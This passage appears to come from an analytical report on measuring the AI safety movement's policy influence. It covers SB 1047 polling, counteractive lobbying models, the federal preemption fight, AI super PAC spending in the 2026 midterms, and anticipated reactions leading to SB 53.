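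Even that support was soft. In AIPI's July poll, 59% of respondents backed the bill, but 52% wanted Newsom to sign it and only 47% wanted their own legislators to vote for it, with 38% unsure. Support for its provisions ranged from 74% for safety measures to 53% for a new state division to oversee developers. And 47% said their representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their own vote. A legislator reading the full results could conclude that the bill was popular but that opposing it would be fairly safe.

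Wording mattered as much on the question of who should regulate. Rosenblatt asked where AI policy was best addressed, and 51% chose the federal government while 25% chose the state. AIPI and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did not act, and 47% wanted California to take the lead while 34% wanted federal rules only. These results are compatible, since people may prefer a national law but still want a state law if Congress doesn't pass one.

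Both sides then tried to reach politicians with their poll results. The Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) publicised AIPI's July result while the bill was moving through the legislature. The Chamber's result appeared in Politico's California newsletter just before the final votes, at first without the full question. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), misleading descriptions of the bill had already influenced its last amendments. If legislators can't tell which poll to believe, each side's polling may cancel out much of the other's effect.

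### Whether advocates can change opinion

One SB 1047 poll told people only good things about the bill, another only bad things, and a third some of each. The polls also differed in date, sample and answer options, so wording may not account for the whole gap in support. A persuasion experiment would give each description to a random part of one sample. With 1,000 people in each part and support near 60%, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points. The researchers would also have to question the same people again weeks later, because legislators have little reason to respond to a brief change of mind.

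Two of the polls tested arguments on their own respondents. After David Binder Research described the bill's main provisions in more detail, support rose from 77% to 82%, a small gain for one-sided information, perhaps because so many people already agreed. In the poll by AIPI and Ball, 62% supported the bill, 54% preferred its supporters' arguments after hearing more from both sides, and 48% sided with its supporters after learning who they were. The questions differed, so the decline is only suggestive, but there is no sign in it that a fuller debate would have increased support.

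Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of each proposal in their survey, so they can conclude that favouring safety made people more likely to choose a proposal. They did not assign anyone to feel threatened by AI, so the experiment did not test whether that feeling changes preferences. People who thought AI risky had a stronger preference for safety, as one would expect if warnings work, but they may have differed from the rest in many other ways. Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI with nuclear energy, where opinion has moved with salient events, and expect views to change as people experience AI's effects. If so, accidents and layoffs may do more to change opinion than any campaign.

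Petrow suggests that scholars find so little influence from political movements because they compare a single movement with a single policy. He instead treated older liberal movements as a group that rises and falls together, and found that they affected both national opinion and the direction of voting in Congress, especially when there were more Democrats. His result may not extend to the AI safety movement, because support for AI regulation crosses party lines and the movement has no obvious place in that group.

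AIPI says it exists to "both gauge and shape public opinion". Its polls are better evidence that it measures opinion than that it changes it. To credit the movement with public support, researchers would need to find that opinion changed more among people who had received its messages than among those who hadn't, and that the change lasted.

### When popularity is not enough

Very popular policies often fail. In data that Gilens collected, Bashir found that changes favoured by at least 80% of middle-income Americans happened within four years only 47% of the time. Changes that neither middle-income nor affluent Americans favoured still happened 23% of the time. Strong public support was associated with roughly double the chance of success, but other factors could still have decided many of the outcomes.

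To find out whether organised advocacy was the other factor, researchers would need to compare AI bills that were about equally popular and faced similar opposition, some with organised backing and some without. If popularity were enough, both kinds would pass at similar rates. If Giugni's joint-effect model is right, most bills without backing would fail. Even then, the lack of backing might not be the cause, because whatever led advocates to neglect a bill may also have made it fail.

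SB 1047 can't show what public support would have achieved alone, because the bill also had energetic sponsors. It passed its first Assembly vote by 41 to 9, but Newsom vetoed it. The veto does show that popularity and organised advocacy together can fail against determined opposition.

Government consultations are a better test of whether scattered opinion influences policy, because ordinary people can take part without belonging to any group. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, studied three consultations on AI. The American one, about models whose weights anyone can download, drew 326 comments, 74% of them from individuals. Australia's drew 510 submissions and Colombia's drew 73. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that officials in all three countries were unresponsive. This fits the view that scattered opinion achieves little, but people who answer a consultation are not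 typical voters, and an official can follow a suggestion without acknowledging it. A stronger test would check whether the final policies moved further towards organisations' requests than towards individuals' requests.

The bills on catastrophic risk that legislators introduced in Rhode Island and Michigan in 2025 may be more useful. A researcher would want a poll with balanced wording in each state, the list of groups that registered support, and the committee's reasons for not proceeding. If a committee chair said that voters liked the bill but nobody had pressed for a hearing, that would be good evidence that popularity alone was not enough. It would also be good evidence if support for regulation in a state had been just as high for years before the movement arrived, but legislators took up the issue only afterwards. Neither finding would show whether advocates had told legislators something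 new about their voters or had simply kept asking. Experiments that randomise contact with legislators are better suited to that question.

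## Lobbying that cancels out opposing lobbying

AI safety advocates rarely lobby unopposed, and opponents can hide the advocates' influence as thoroughly as allies can. If a trade association turns five legislators against a bill and advocates win the same five back, the vote is the same as if neither had lobbied. Political scientists call the advocates' work counteractive lobbying, because it aims to offset an opponent's. The theory and the statistical work come from other fields. For AI, the best material is the fight over whether Congress should override state laws and the money that both sides spent on the 2026 midterm elections.

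### Why a group lobbies its friends

Lobbyists spend much of their time on legislators who already agree with them. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, trace this observation to a 1963 study of American trade policy. This behavior is puzzling if the purpose of lobbying is to change minds.

David Austen-Smith and John Wright offered an explanation in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994). In their model, two groups want opposite votes from the same legislator, who is unsure what the vote will lead to and how constituents will judge it. Lobbying supplies information about both, which the groups must pay to gather. The legislator knows that lobbyists have reason to mislead, but can check their claims with some effort.

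An example with invented numbers shows how this leads a group to lobby a legislator who already plans to vote its way. A senator thinks there is a 70% chance that voters want a bill, and will vote for it if that chance is above 50%.

1. If nobody lobbies, the senator votes yes. The bill's supporters have nothing to gain from lobbying and save their money.
2. The opponents will lose unless they act. They bring a poll result that is three times as likely if voters dislike the bill as if they want it. This changes the odds from 7 to 3 in favour to 7 to 9, a chance of 44%, and the senator now plans to vote no.
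3. The supporters now have a reason to lobby their friend. They bring equally strong evidence for the bill, the odds return to 7 to 3, and the senator votes yes.

Both sides lobbied and the vote stayed the same, but the supporters would have lost it if they had not replied. (The opponents wouldn't bother if they were sure of a full reply, so the story needs some doubt about whether the supporters will respond or what their evidence will show.)

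If a senator starts at 30%, the supporters have to act first, and the opponents are the ones defending a friend. The theory therefore predicts that groups will lobby unfriendly legislators whether or not anyone else does, but will lobby friendly ones only when an opponent is lobbying them too.

Austen-Smith and Wright tested this on Ronald Reagan's nomination of Robert Bork to the Supreme Court, which the Senate rejected by 58 votes to 42 in 1987. The case suited the theory because groups took firm positions for or against Bork and lobbied hard. Austen-Smith and Wright examined which senators each side lobbied and found the predicted pattern. In *Lobbying for Justice*, Caldeira and Wright (1998) later took the similar view that groups in such fights tell senators and voters how a nominee is likely to behave on the Court, and tell senators what their voters want.

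In *The Multiple Ambiguities of "Counteractive Lobbying"* (1996), Frank Baumgartner and Beth Leech disputed the theory and the evidence for it. Austen-Smith and Wright defended both in *Theory and evidence for counteractive lobbying* (1996). The Bork fight is a poor case for settling the dispute because, on such a contentious nomination, most senators who might change their votes will hear from both sides. A group that lobbies friendly senators to answer an opponent therefore looks much like one that lobbies them for any other reason.

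Hall and Deardorff propose one such reason, which they call a "legislative subsidy". Legislators have little time and few staff, so a group can help those who share its goals do more toward them by supplying research, drafting and political advice. It can do this even when nobody is lobbying against it, and without changing any legislator's mind.

Lobbying on California's AI bills probably included both subsidy and counteractive lobbying. SB 53's sponsors worked with Senator Wiener from an early draft, which looks like a subsidy. Each side publicised its own polls on SB 1047 as the votes approached, which looks counteractive. A study that counts all of this as "lobbying" combines work that may have produced a bill with work that only kept a bill from losing support.

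### How matched lobbying hides its effect

Let $Y$ be the strictness of a law on the scale from 0 to 10, $A$ the advocates' lobbying and $B$ their opponents' lobbying, both in hundreds of hours. Suppose that

$$Y = c + aA - bB,$$

where $c$ is the law that would pass if nobody lobbied, and $a$ and $b$ are the effects of a hundred hours from each side. Suppose also that the advocates respond to their opponents in a fixed proportion, so that $A = kB$. Then $B = A/k$, and

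$$Y = c + \left(a - \frac{b}{k}\right)A.$$

A researcher who compares laws using only the advocates' hours will estimate $a - b/k$ instead of $a$. The $-b/k$ term is omitted-variable bias from leaving out the opponents' lobbying, and it makes the advocates look weaker than they are.

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, the estimate depends heavily on how fully the advocates can match their opponents:

| Advocates' hours for each opposing hour ($k$) | True effect of 100 hours | Estimated effect |
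|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

When both sides lobby for the same number of hours, the advocates' work can still affect the law, though it seems to do nothing. Suppose $c$ is 5 and each side puts in 600 hours. The law comes out at 5, but if the advocates withdrew while their opponents carried on, it would fall to $5 - 0.5 \times 6 = 2$. When advocates can put in only half as many hours as their opponents, their work appears to backfire, because they work hardest on the bills where the opposition is strongest.

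Measuring the opponents' lobbying and adding it to the analysis can solve this problem only if the matching is inexact. If it is exact, no bill in the data has more or less advocacy than its opposition would predict, and an $a$ and $b$ of 0.5 fit the record no better than an $a$ and $b$ of 5. The researcher needs bills on which the advocates lobbied more or less than usual for an unrelated reason, such as a grant that arrived late. In the equation $A = kB + u$, $A$ is the advocates' lobbying, $B$ is the opponents' lobbying, and $u$ is the part of $A$ that is due to unrelated reasons.

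The less $u$ varies, the more bills the researcher needs. With $n$ bills, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate of $a$) is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in strictness that lobbying doesn't explain and $s$ is the spread of $u$. Let $\sigma$ be 2 points. If $s$ is 200 hours, 16 bills bring the standard error down to 0.25, half the true effect. If the matching is tighter and $s$ is only 50 hours, the same precision takes 256 bills. Few legislatures have voted on a bill about catastrophic AI risk at all.

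The effect of withdrawing also depends on who is responding to whom. The three-point loss from the advocates' withdrawal assumed that their opponents would keep lobbying. If the opponents lobby only because the advocates do, they would stop too, and the law would stay at 5. In that case $a - b/k$ is the right answer for an advocate deciding whether to lobby more, because it includes the response that the extra lobbying would provoke. The total hours and outcomes are identical in the two cases, so a researcher has to find out which side started.

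### Putting both camps in one model

Egerod and Junk (2022), in *Competitive Lobbying in the Influence Production Process*, tried to measure how much one side's strength reduces the other's success. They used data on the same 50 policy issues in five European countries that Rasmussen and colleagues studied, and grouped the advocates on each issue into a camp for change and a camp against it, 96 camps in all. They counted a camp as successful if policy at the end of the period was what it wanted.

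Their method comes from spatial econometrics, which economists developed to study how events in one place affect its neighbours. Here a camp's "neighbour" is its opponent on the same issue. The model is

$$y = \rho W y + X\beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is success, $X$ holds the camps' characteristics, $\beta$ their effects and $\varepsilon$ everything else. $W$ is a table recording which camps oppose each other, so $Wy$ is the opponent's success, and $\rho$ measures how closely the two are linked. For camps 1 and 2 and a single characteristic $x$, leaving out $\varepsilon$, the model becomes two equations:

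$$y_1 = \rho y_2 + \beta x_1, \qquad y_2 = \rho y_1 + \beta x_2.$$

Solving them gives

$$y_1 = \frac{\beta x_1 + \rho\beta x_2}{1-\rho^2}.$$

So a camp's success depends on its own characteristics and its opponent's, and the opponent's have $\rho$ times the effect. Egerod and Junk estimated $\rho$ at about −0.65, controlling for the camps' resources and cooperation, public support, the issue's salience, the country, and whether a camp was defending the status quo.

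| Increase of about one standard deviation | Camp's own chance of success | Opponent's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Relative size of the camp | +16 points | −9.5 points |
| Diversity of the groups in it | +12.5 points | −7 points |

Much of the negative link between opposing camps' success follows from how Egerod and Junk measured success. When one camp scored 1, its opponent scored 0, so the two results would be perfectly opposed even if governments decided every issue at random. Before adding any controls, they estimated the link at −0.98 and could not rule out −1. Camp size has a similar problem, because they measured it as a share of the advocates on both sides, so one camp's share can grow only if the other's shrinks. The results suggest that larger and more varied camps win more often, but they are much weaker evidence about how far one side's lobbying undoes the other's.

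The study also assumes that a camp can't quickly increase its effort to match a stronger opponent. Egerod and Junk take this point from the economist Gary Becker's 1983 theory of competing pressure groups. If the weaker camp can respond, both sides push harder and their relative pressure hardly changes. The stronger camp gains if the weaker one has run out of money or members. The number of organisations willing to back a bill may be slow to change, but the midterms showed that money can arrive within months.

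The link was much weaker in the other two settings. Among 1,783 American lobbying firms that shared clients, $\rho$ was −0.026. Among companies seeking tariffs against underpriced imports, it was −0.023 for rivals making the same product. It rose to 0.015 when the comparison included other products, because one company's tariff set a precedent that helped others in its industry. State AI laws may set precedents in the same way, as California's and New York's did for Illinois.

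Anyone applying the method to AI bills should score the outcome by how strict the law is, or score each provision separately. A bill such as SB 315 can then count as a partial success for advocates, companies and Senate Republicans, who all got amendments, and one side's gain in the model is no longer necessarily the other's loss.

### The fight over federal preemption

In most state capitols, the AI safety movement wants new rules and much of the industry wants none. In Congress, the companies that favour preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws, are the ones who need a new law, and the movement only has to block it.

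In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Markup (2025) reported that the Senate then cut the ban to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of \$500 million for AI infrastructure and broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Another attempt came late in 2025, when House Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in early December. On 11 December, Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a preemption bill. He was still pressing for a single federal framework in August 2026, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026). The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would also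 have overridden some state laws.

So far, advocates have helped to preserve the status quo. This influence could matter more than any single law, but a study of enacted laws would miss it. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted frontier AI laws or brought them into force since July 2025, and a ban on state AI laws could have made them unenforceable.

But many others opposed the ban. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against it, as did a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general. Child-safety groups opposed it, and so did musicians who wanted to keep state protections against AI imitations of their voices. The Markup reported that after the vote, Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" Anthropic also opposed the ban.

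The 99 votes are weak evidence of how strong any of these opponents were, because even Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. The outcome had been much less certain two days earlier, when Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on the five-year version. Blackburn then withdrew her support and sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. Researchers studying influence should therefore try to find out who changed her mind. She said that the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting children, artists and conservatives. She did not list catastrophic risk, which suggests that the movement's allies persuaded her. Advocates may still have helped those allies to organise, or supplied them with arguments.

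Successfully defending the status quo is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems, because stopping a law is usually easier than passing one. Egerod and Junk presumably controlled for this advantage for that reason. It could explain both Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the defeat of the federal ban, regardless of who opposed the new law in each case, but it can't explain SB 53 or SB 315.

Repeated attempts make even a small defensive effect important, but hard to detect. Suppose each attempt at preemption would have a 30% chance of passing without the advocates and a 20% chance with them. The chance of surviving three attempts is then $0.7^3 = 34\%$ without them and $0.8^3 = 51\%$ with them. An effect of ten points per attempt has grown to 17. But a researcher who starts out thinking that the advocates are equally likely to have this effect or none, and then sees three attempts fail,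 should raise the probability only to

$$\frac{0.51}{0.51+0.34} = 60\%.$$

Changes in the coalition could help show whose opposition mattered. In his December 2025 order, Trump said the proposed federal bill should not preempt state child-safety laws. If that exemption satisfied the child-safety groups and a preemption bill still failed, those groups' opposition was probably not essential to defeating it. If the bill passed, the advocates and the remaining opponents were too weak to stop it by themselves.

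### The money in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the largest network of pro-industry AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. (A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.) The network started in August 2025 with about \$100 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave \$25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors.

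Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action late in 2025 to oppose Leading the Future. It is a non-profit with three associated committees, one supporting Democrats, one Republicans and one both. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that the group's organisers attributed a surge in donations to a backlash against the pro-industry money. If they are right, Leading the Future's spending produced part of the opposition to it. That also suggests that the industry moved first, so Public First Action could not have expected its opponents to withdraw if it did.

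Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic would give Public First Action \$20 million, on top of \$20 million in February. At the end of June, the company had supplied a quarter of the group's money. Public First Action says that it works on "mitigating major AI risks", which fits the movement's purpose, but not all of its spending can count as the movement's when one company provides so much of the money. The July gift can't be counted as election spending, because an Anthropic spokesperson quoted in 中财网's *Anthropic再捐2000万支持AI监管政策* (2026) said that the money could not go towards influencing elections at any level. It could still have freed other donations for campaigns.

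Estimates of spending by AI super PACs differ. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts it at \$79 million across 68 seats. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives \$72.3 million, of which pro-industry committees spent \$27.9 million and committees favouring stronger rules spent \$44.4 million. The \$44.4 million includes spending by groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which are allies of the movement because their main concern is the power of AI companies. By Gage's count, the side that wanted regulation spent about \$1.60 for every dollar the other side spent.

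The two networks disagree less than the spending suggests. CNBC reported that both support some safeguards and that their biggest difference is over preemption. Leading the Future says it supports New York's RAISE Act, although its main target was one of the politicians who wrote the act.

### The Bores race

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly and co-author of the RAISE Act, ran in June 2026 for the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than \$8.1 million against him and Public First spent about \$15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member.

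Public First may have won Bores many votes even though he lost with \$15 million of support. Lasher was already the favourite and had \$10 million of help from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, as Fortune (2026) noted. The attacks on Bores may also have helped him, since KERA News (2026) reported that the main effect of the advertising from both sides seemed to be to make him better known in a crowded field. If so, Public First was not offsetting much damage.

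The race probably made little difference to AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, so a supporter of regulation would win the nomination whether he or Bores came first. The industry had not attacked Lasher in the same way, which fits better with Leading the Future wanting to make an example of Bores than with it wanting to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress. Before the vote, the writer Molly White told NPR that a major aim of the super PACs was to send a message to other candidates (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

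Brad Carson, who leads Public First, said afterwards that the fight had raised AI safety "as a salient issue" and that he would welcome another. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, replied in an article that Encode reposted, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed". Polls taken in the district before and after the advertising could test Carson's claim, especially if they asked voters to name the issues that mattered to them without mentioning AI.

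### Why win rates do not measure influence

A political committee can raise its win rate by spending on candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

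A committee's win rate can be a very misleading measure of its influence. In a hypothetical case, one committee backs 20 candidates who each have a 99% chance of winning with or without its help, while another backs 20 candidates in close races and raises each one's chance from 40% to 50%. The first committee would almost certainly have the higher win rate, even though only the second improved its candidates' chances.

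| | Expected wins without the money | Expected wins with it | Win rate | Seats gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe seats | 19.8 | 19.8 | 99% | 0 |
| Close races | 8 | 10 | 50% | 2 |

Only the committee with the worse record changed anything. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent about \$10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. That spending may still buy goodwill from members of Congress, but the victories are not evidence that it does.

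National politics also affected the results. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reported the morning after that they had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans. Gage names these candidates and results:

| Backed by | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, outside safe seats | Jared Moskowitz won | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout lost |
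| Public First network | Scott Wiener, Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter and Bob Brooks won | Pete Ricketts won; Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost |

Someone who guessed that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have got 12 of these 13 right. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. Public First did better overall than Leading the Future mainly because more of its candidates in this list were Democrats.

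Graham's defeat in South Carolina may owe more to anger about data centres, or to the national swing, than to anything the AI safety movement did. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and voters in other states rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure that day. The amount that Leading the Future spent on her is also uncertain. Stan gives \$4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly \$4.1 million of AI money in total.

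A perfect record can also be weak evidence of influence. Tomorrow Together, which favours regulation of AI and data centres, spent against six Republicans, and all six lost, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. If each had an 80% chance of losing anyway, and the results were independent, there would be a 26% chance of all six losing without the group's spending. A national swing makes the results move together, so the true chance would be higher. Hiscott and Hendrycks say it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results. They cite a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living.

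Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Matched spending would look that way to both sides even if each would lose ground by stopping, but so would spending that had no effect at all.

A better measure would compare each backed candidate's vote share with that of similar candidates from the same party, in similar districts, who received no AI money. Races in which only one network spent would be the most useful, because no opposing money would hide the effect. The comparison would still overstate the effect of the spending if the committees picked candidates who were already doing well. It would also miss any politician who saw what happened to Bores and decided not to write an AI bill.

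## Influence that works before anyone lobbies

If a politician drops an AI bill after watching Leading the Future spend millions against Alex Bores, the network's money has influenced them, even if nobody from the network called. Political scientists call this an anticipated reaction, because the politician adjusts in advance to the response they expect. Researchers then have no meeting, vote or donation to count. Most of the theory comes from work on foreign policy, city government and European interest groups. The best evidence from AI policy is California's route from SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024, to SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later.

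### From Friedrich to the second face of power

The political scientist Carl Friedrich formulated the "rule of anticipated reactions" in the 1930s. He illustrated it with a story about Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how far public opinion influenced foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one occasion when it had forced a change, a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich thought this overlooked nearly all of the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would take their next move, and because they usually guessed right, they seldom had to back down. He concluded that a group that has forced even one visible reversal probably has a good deal of influence that nobody sees.

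Herbert Simon's *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* (1953) treats the rule of anticipated reactions as a measurement problem. A cause normally comes before its effect, but here the person under influence acts first and the influential person may never act at all. The order of events is therefore a poor guide to who influenced whom, and a researcher has to find out what people expected as well as what they did.

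In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Bachrach and Baratz used this point to criticize Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl had judged influence largely by how often people started a policy or vetoed someone else's. By that test, the city's Citizens Action Commission had almost no power, because it neither initiated nor vetoed any of Mayor Richard Lee's proposals. But Dahl had also noticed that Lee was skilled at judging what the commission would accept. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would dislike. They called open decision-making the first face of power. The second is the power to keep an issue from coming up for decision, for instance by maintaining values and procedures that exclude it.

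Critics asked how anyone could show that something had failed to happen for this reason. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) added that the theory confused covert control with a general bias in the political system, and gave researchers little practical help. The criticism is fair for New Haven, because the commission would leave the mayor's proposals alone whether everybody feared it or nobody heeded it. To distinguish these cases, a researcher would need to see what happened when the mayor misjudged the commission, or what he proposed once it could no longer hurt him. Bachrach and Baratz accepted that they had to answer the criticism, and went on to study anti-poverty policy in Baltimore.

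In 2013, the political scientist David Lowery argued that even lobbying studies that compare a government's first proposal with the final law fail if the first draft already reflects the pressure officials expected. Suppose officials would prefer a law of strictness 2, but draft a 5 because they expect trouble from advocates who want an 8, and then pass the draft unchanged. The advocates have moved the law 3 points towards their ideal, but the comparison shows no movement.

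### Asking for less than you want

Now suppose that the advocates themselves adjust, publicly asking for a 5 when they want an 8, and get the 5. They have everything they asked for, but the law falls 3 points short of what they want. Their influence still depends on what would have passed without them, which neither comparison measures.

Asking for a 5 can make sense even for a group that wants an 8. Let $x$ be the strictness of the bill, let having no law count as 0, and suppose that the chance of the governor signing is $1 - x/10$. The strictness the group can expect is then

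$$x\left(1-\frac{x}{10}\right),$$

which is highest when $x$ is 5. A bill of strictness 8 has a 20% chance and an expected value of 1.6, while a 5 has a 50% chance and an expected value of 2.5. If the industry were weaker, so that each point of strictness cost only 5 percentage points of support instead of 10, the same group would do best to ask for the full 8. The industry has therefore taken 3 points off the request without lobbying against it.

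In this example, every group whose ideal is 5 or more would ask for exactly 5. A researcher can't tell from the request whether a group gave up a lot, a little or nothing, so success measured against it is inflated by an unknown amount. An encyclopedia entry, *Nondecision Making*, treats this kind of restraint by the weaker party as one way that power keeps demands off the agenda. The opposite error is also possible, because a group that wants a 5 may ask for an 8 to leave room for bargaining. If it gets the 5, a researcher who believed the request would mistake complete success for partial success.

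### What sponsors, companies and officials leave out

Legislators trim their own bills to get them through a committee or past a governor. A researcher who compares later versions only with the first published draft misses any concessions made before it, which understates the opponents' influence and makes the movement look stronger than it was. But the sponsor may also have strengthened that draft to please advocates, in which case the comparison misses the movement's influence too.

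Changes made after a bill is introduced are easier to see than those made before. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes a change, made before a committee vote, that gave oversight to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, to be appointed by the governor and legislature. No comparable record shows which ideas Senator Wiener and the sponsors rejected before he introduced the bill.

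Companies can adopt voluntary rules to make a law seem unnecessary. If they do so because advocates have made a law likely, the movement has changed how they behave, but researchers who study only legislation will count the missing law as a failure. If legislators later copy the voluntary rules, the law will appear to change very little, which also hides the movement's influence. Advocates may still have reason to be disappointed with the voluntary rules. If the rules are worth 2 points and prevent a law worth 5, the movement has gained 2 points compared with having no rules and lost 3 compared with the law.

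In 2025, experts advising California's governor asked for comments on a draft report that drew lessons from the tobacco and oil industries. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), some respondents objected that AI companies were more cooperative than tobacco and oil companies, because they already published safety reports and policies on scaling up their models. The objection shows how voluntary rules can weaken the case for compulsory ones, though it doesn't show why the companies adopted those practices.

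Officials also drop options before anyone outside government hears of them. If they drop strict ones for fear of the industry, the movement seems to get most of what was on offer, which inflates its apparent success. If they drop weak ones because they expect advocates to accuse them of ignoring a catastrophe, this hides its influence. *Structural Power and Public Policy* offers a model of when politicians give way to business. It depends on how much breaking a pledge would damage a politician's reputation, compared with the votes they would lose if the policy had bad effects. It also depends on how large the damage to business's reputation is compared with what it spends on lobbying. The power of business therefore varies by issue, and a politician who has made a public promise should be harder to sway.

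Some of these adjustments make the movement's influence look larger than it is and others hide it, so a researcher can't correct for them by raising or lowering every estimate.

### Getting results without lobbying

Most lobbying studies examine only the issues on which groups lobbied. *Structural lobbying power* also included groups that lobbied little or not at all. It surveyed European interest group leaders about how far policy had matched their goals, both on Covid-19 and on other subjects, and compared groups by how much they had lobbied.

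Larger organisations had an advantage even when they lobbied little. Business groups and groups from economically more important sectors also reported more success on Covid-19 policy. The study describes this as a form of structural power, in which decisions automatically favour some economically important interests.

That interpretation is plausible, but these results don't establish it. The leaders reported their own impressions, and the head of a large organisation may be more inclined to think things went well. Groups may also lobby little because policy already suits them, in which case their success explains their lack of lobbying, not the other way round. And governments had reasons to protect large sectors in a pandemic besides fear of them, such as saving jobs.

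Even so, the study shows why comparing active lobbyists can mislead. Suppose large organisations get 60% of what they want without lobbying and 65% with it, while small ones get 30% without lobbying and 50% with it. Lobbying helps the small organisations four times as much, but the large ones do better in both cases. Researchers who looked only at active lobbyists would see just the 65% and the 50%, and could conclude that large organisations are better at lobbying.

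AI companies probably have an advantage of this kind over the AI safety movement, which employs few people and pays little tax. Near the start of his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He didn't say that they might leave, perhaps because the risk was already obvious. But that same day, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action used the same figure in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) to argue that the veto was a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

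### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). Newsom gave an early hint of his doubts in May when, asked about the bill, he said lawmakers had to balance responding to calls for regulation against overdoing it (KQED, *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*).

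The sponsors therefore had months to make the bill more acceptable to him, and it did become milder, partly in response to Anthropic. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) explains that the bill still included a form of liability for developers when the legislature passed it in August. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes "ferocious pushback by industry" before the veto, involving 165 companies and organisations.

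If the sponsors expected their concessions to be enough, they misjudged Newsom's reaction. Such mistakes are useful to researchers because they leave evidence of what an official would refuse. If the sponsors had guessed correctly and introduced a transparency bill in 2024, Newsom might have signed it, and nothing on record would have suggested that he would refuse a stronger one. By Friedrich's rule, the veto also gives reason to suspect that the governor, and the companies whose concerns he shared, influenced later California bills they said very little about.

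Newsom's main stated objection was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He said smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data. But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, writing that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

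Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that Newsom enlisted experts to help the state on the same day he vetoed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. It published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. The report took no position on any bill, but recommended more transparency from developers, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation of models and a system for reporting harmful incidents.

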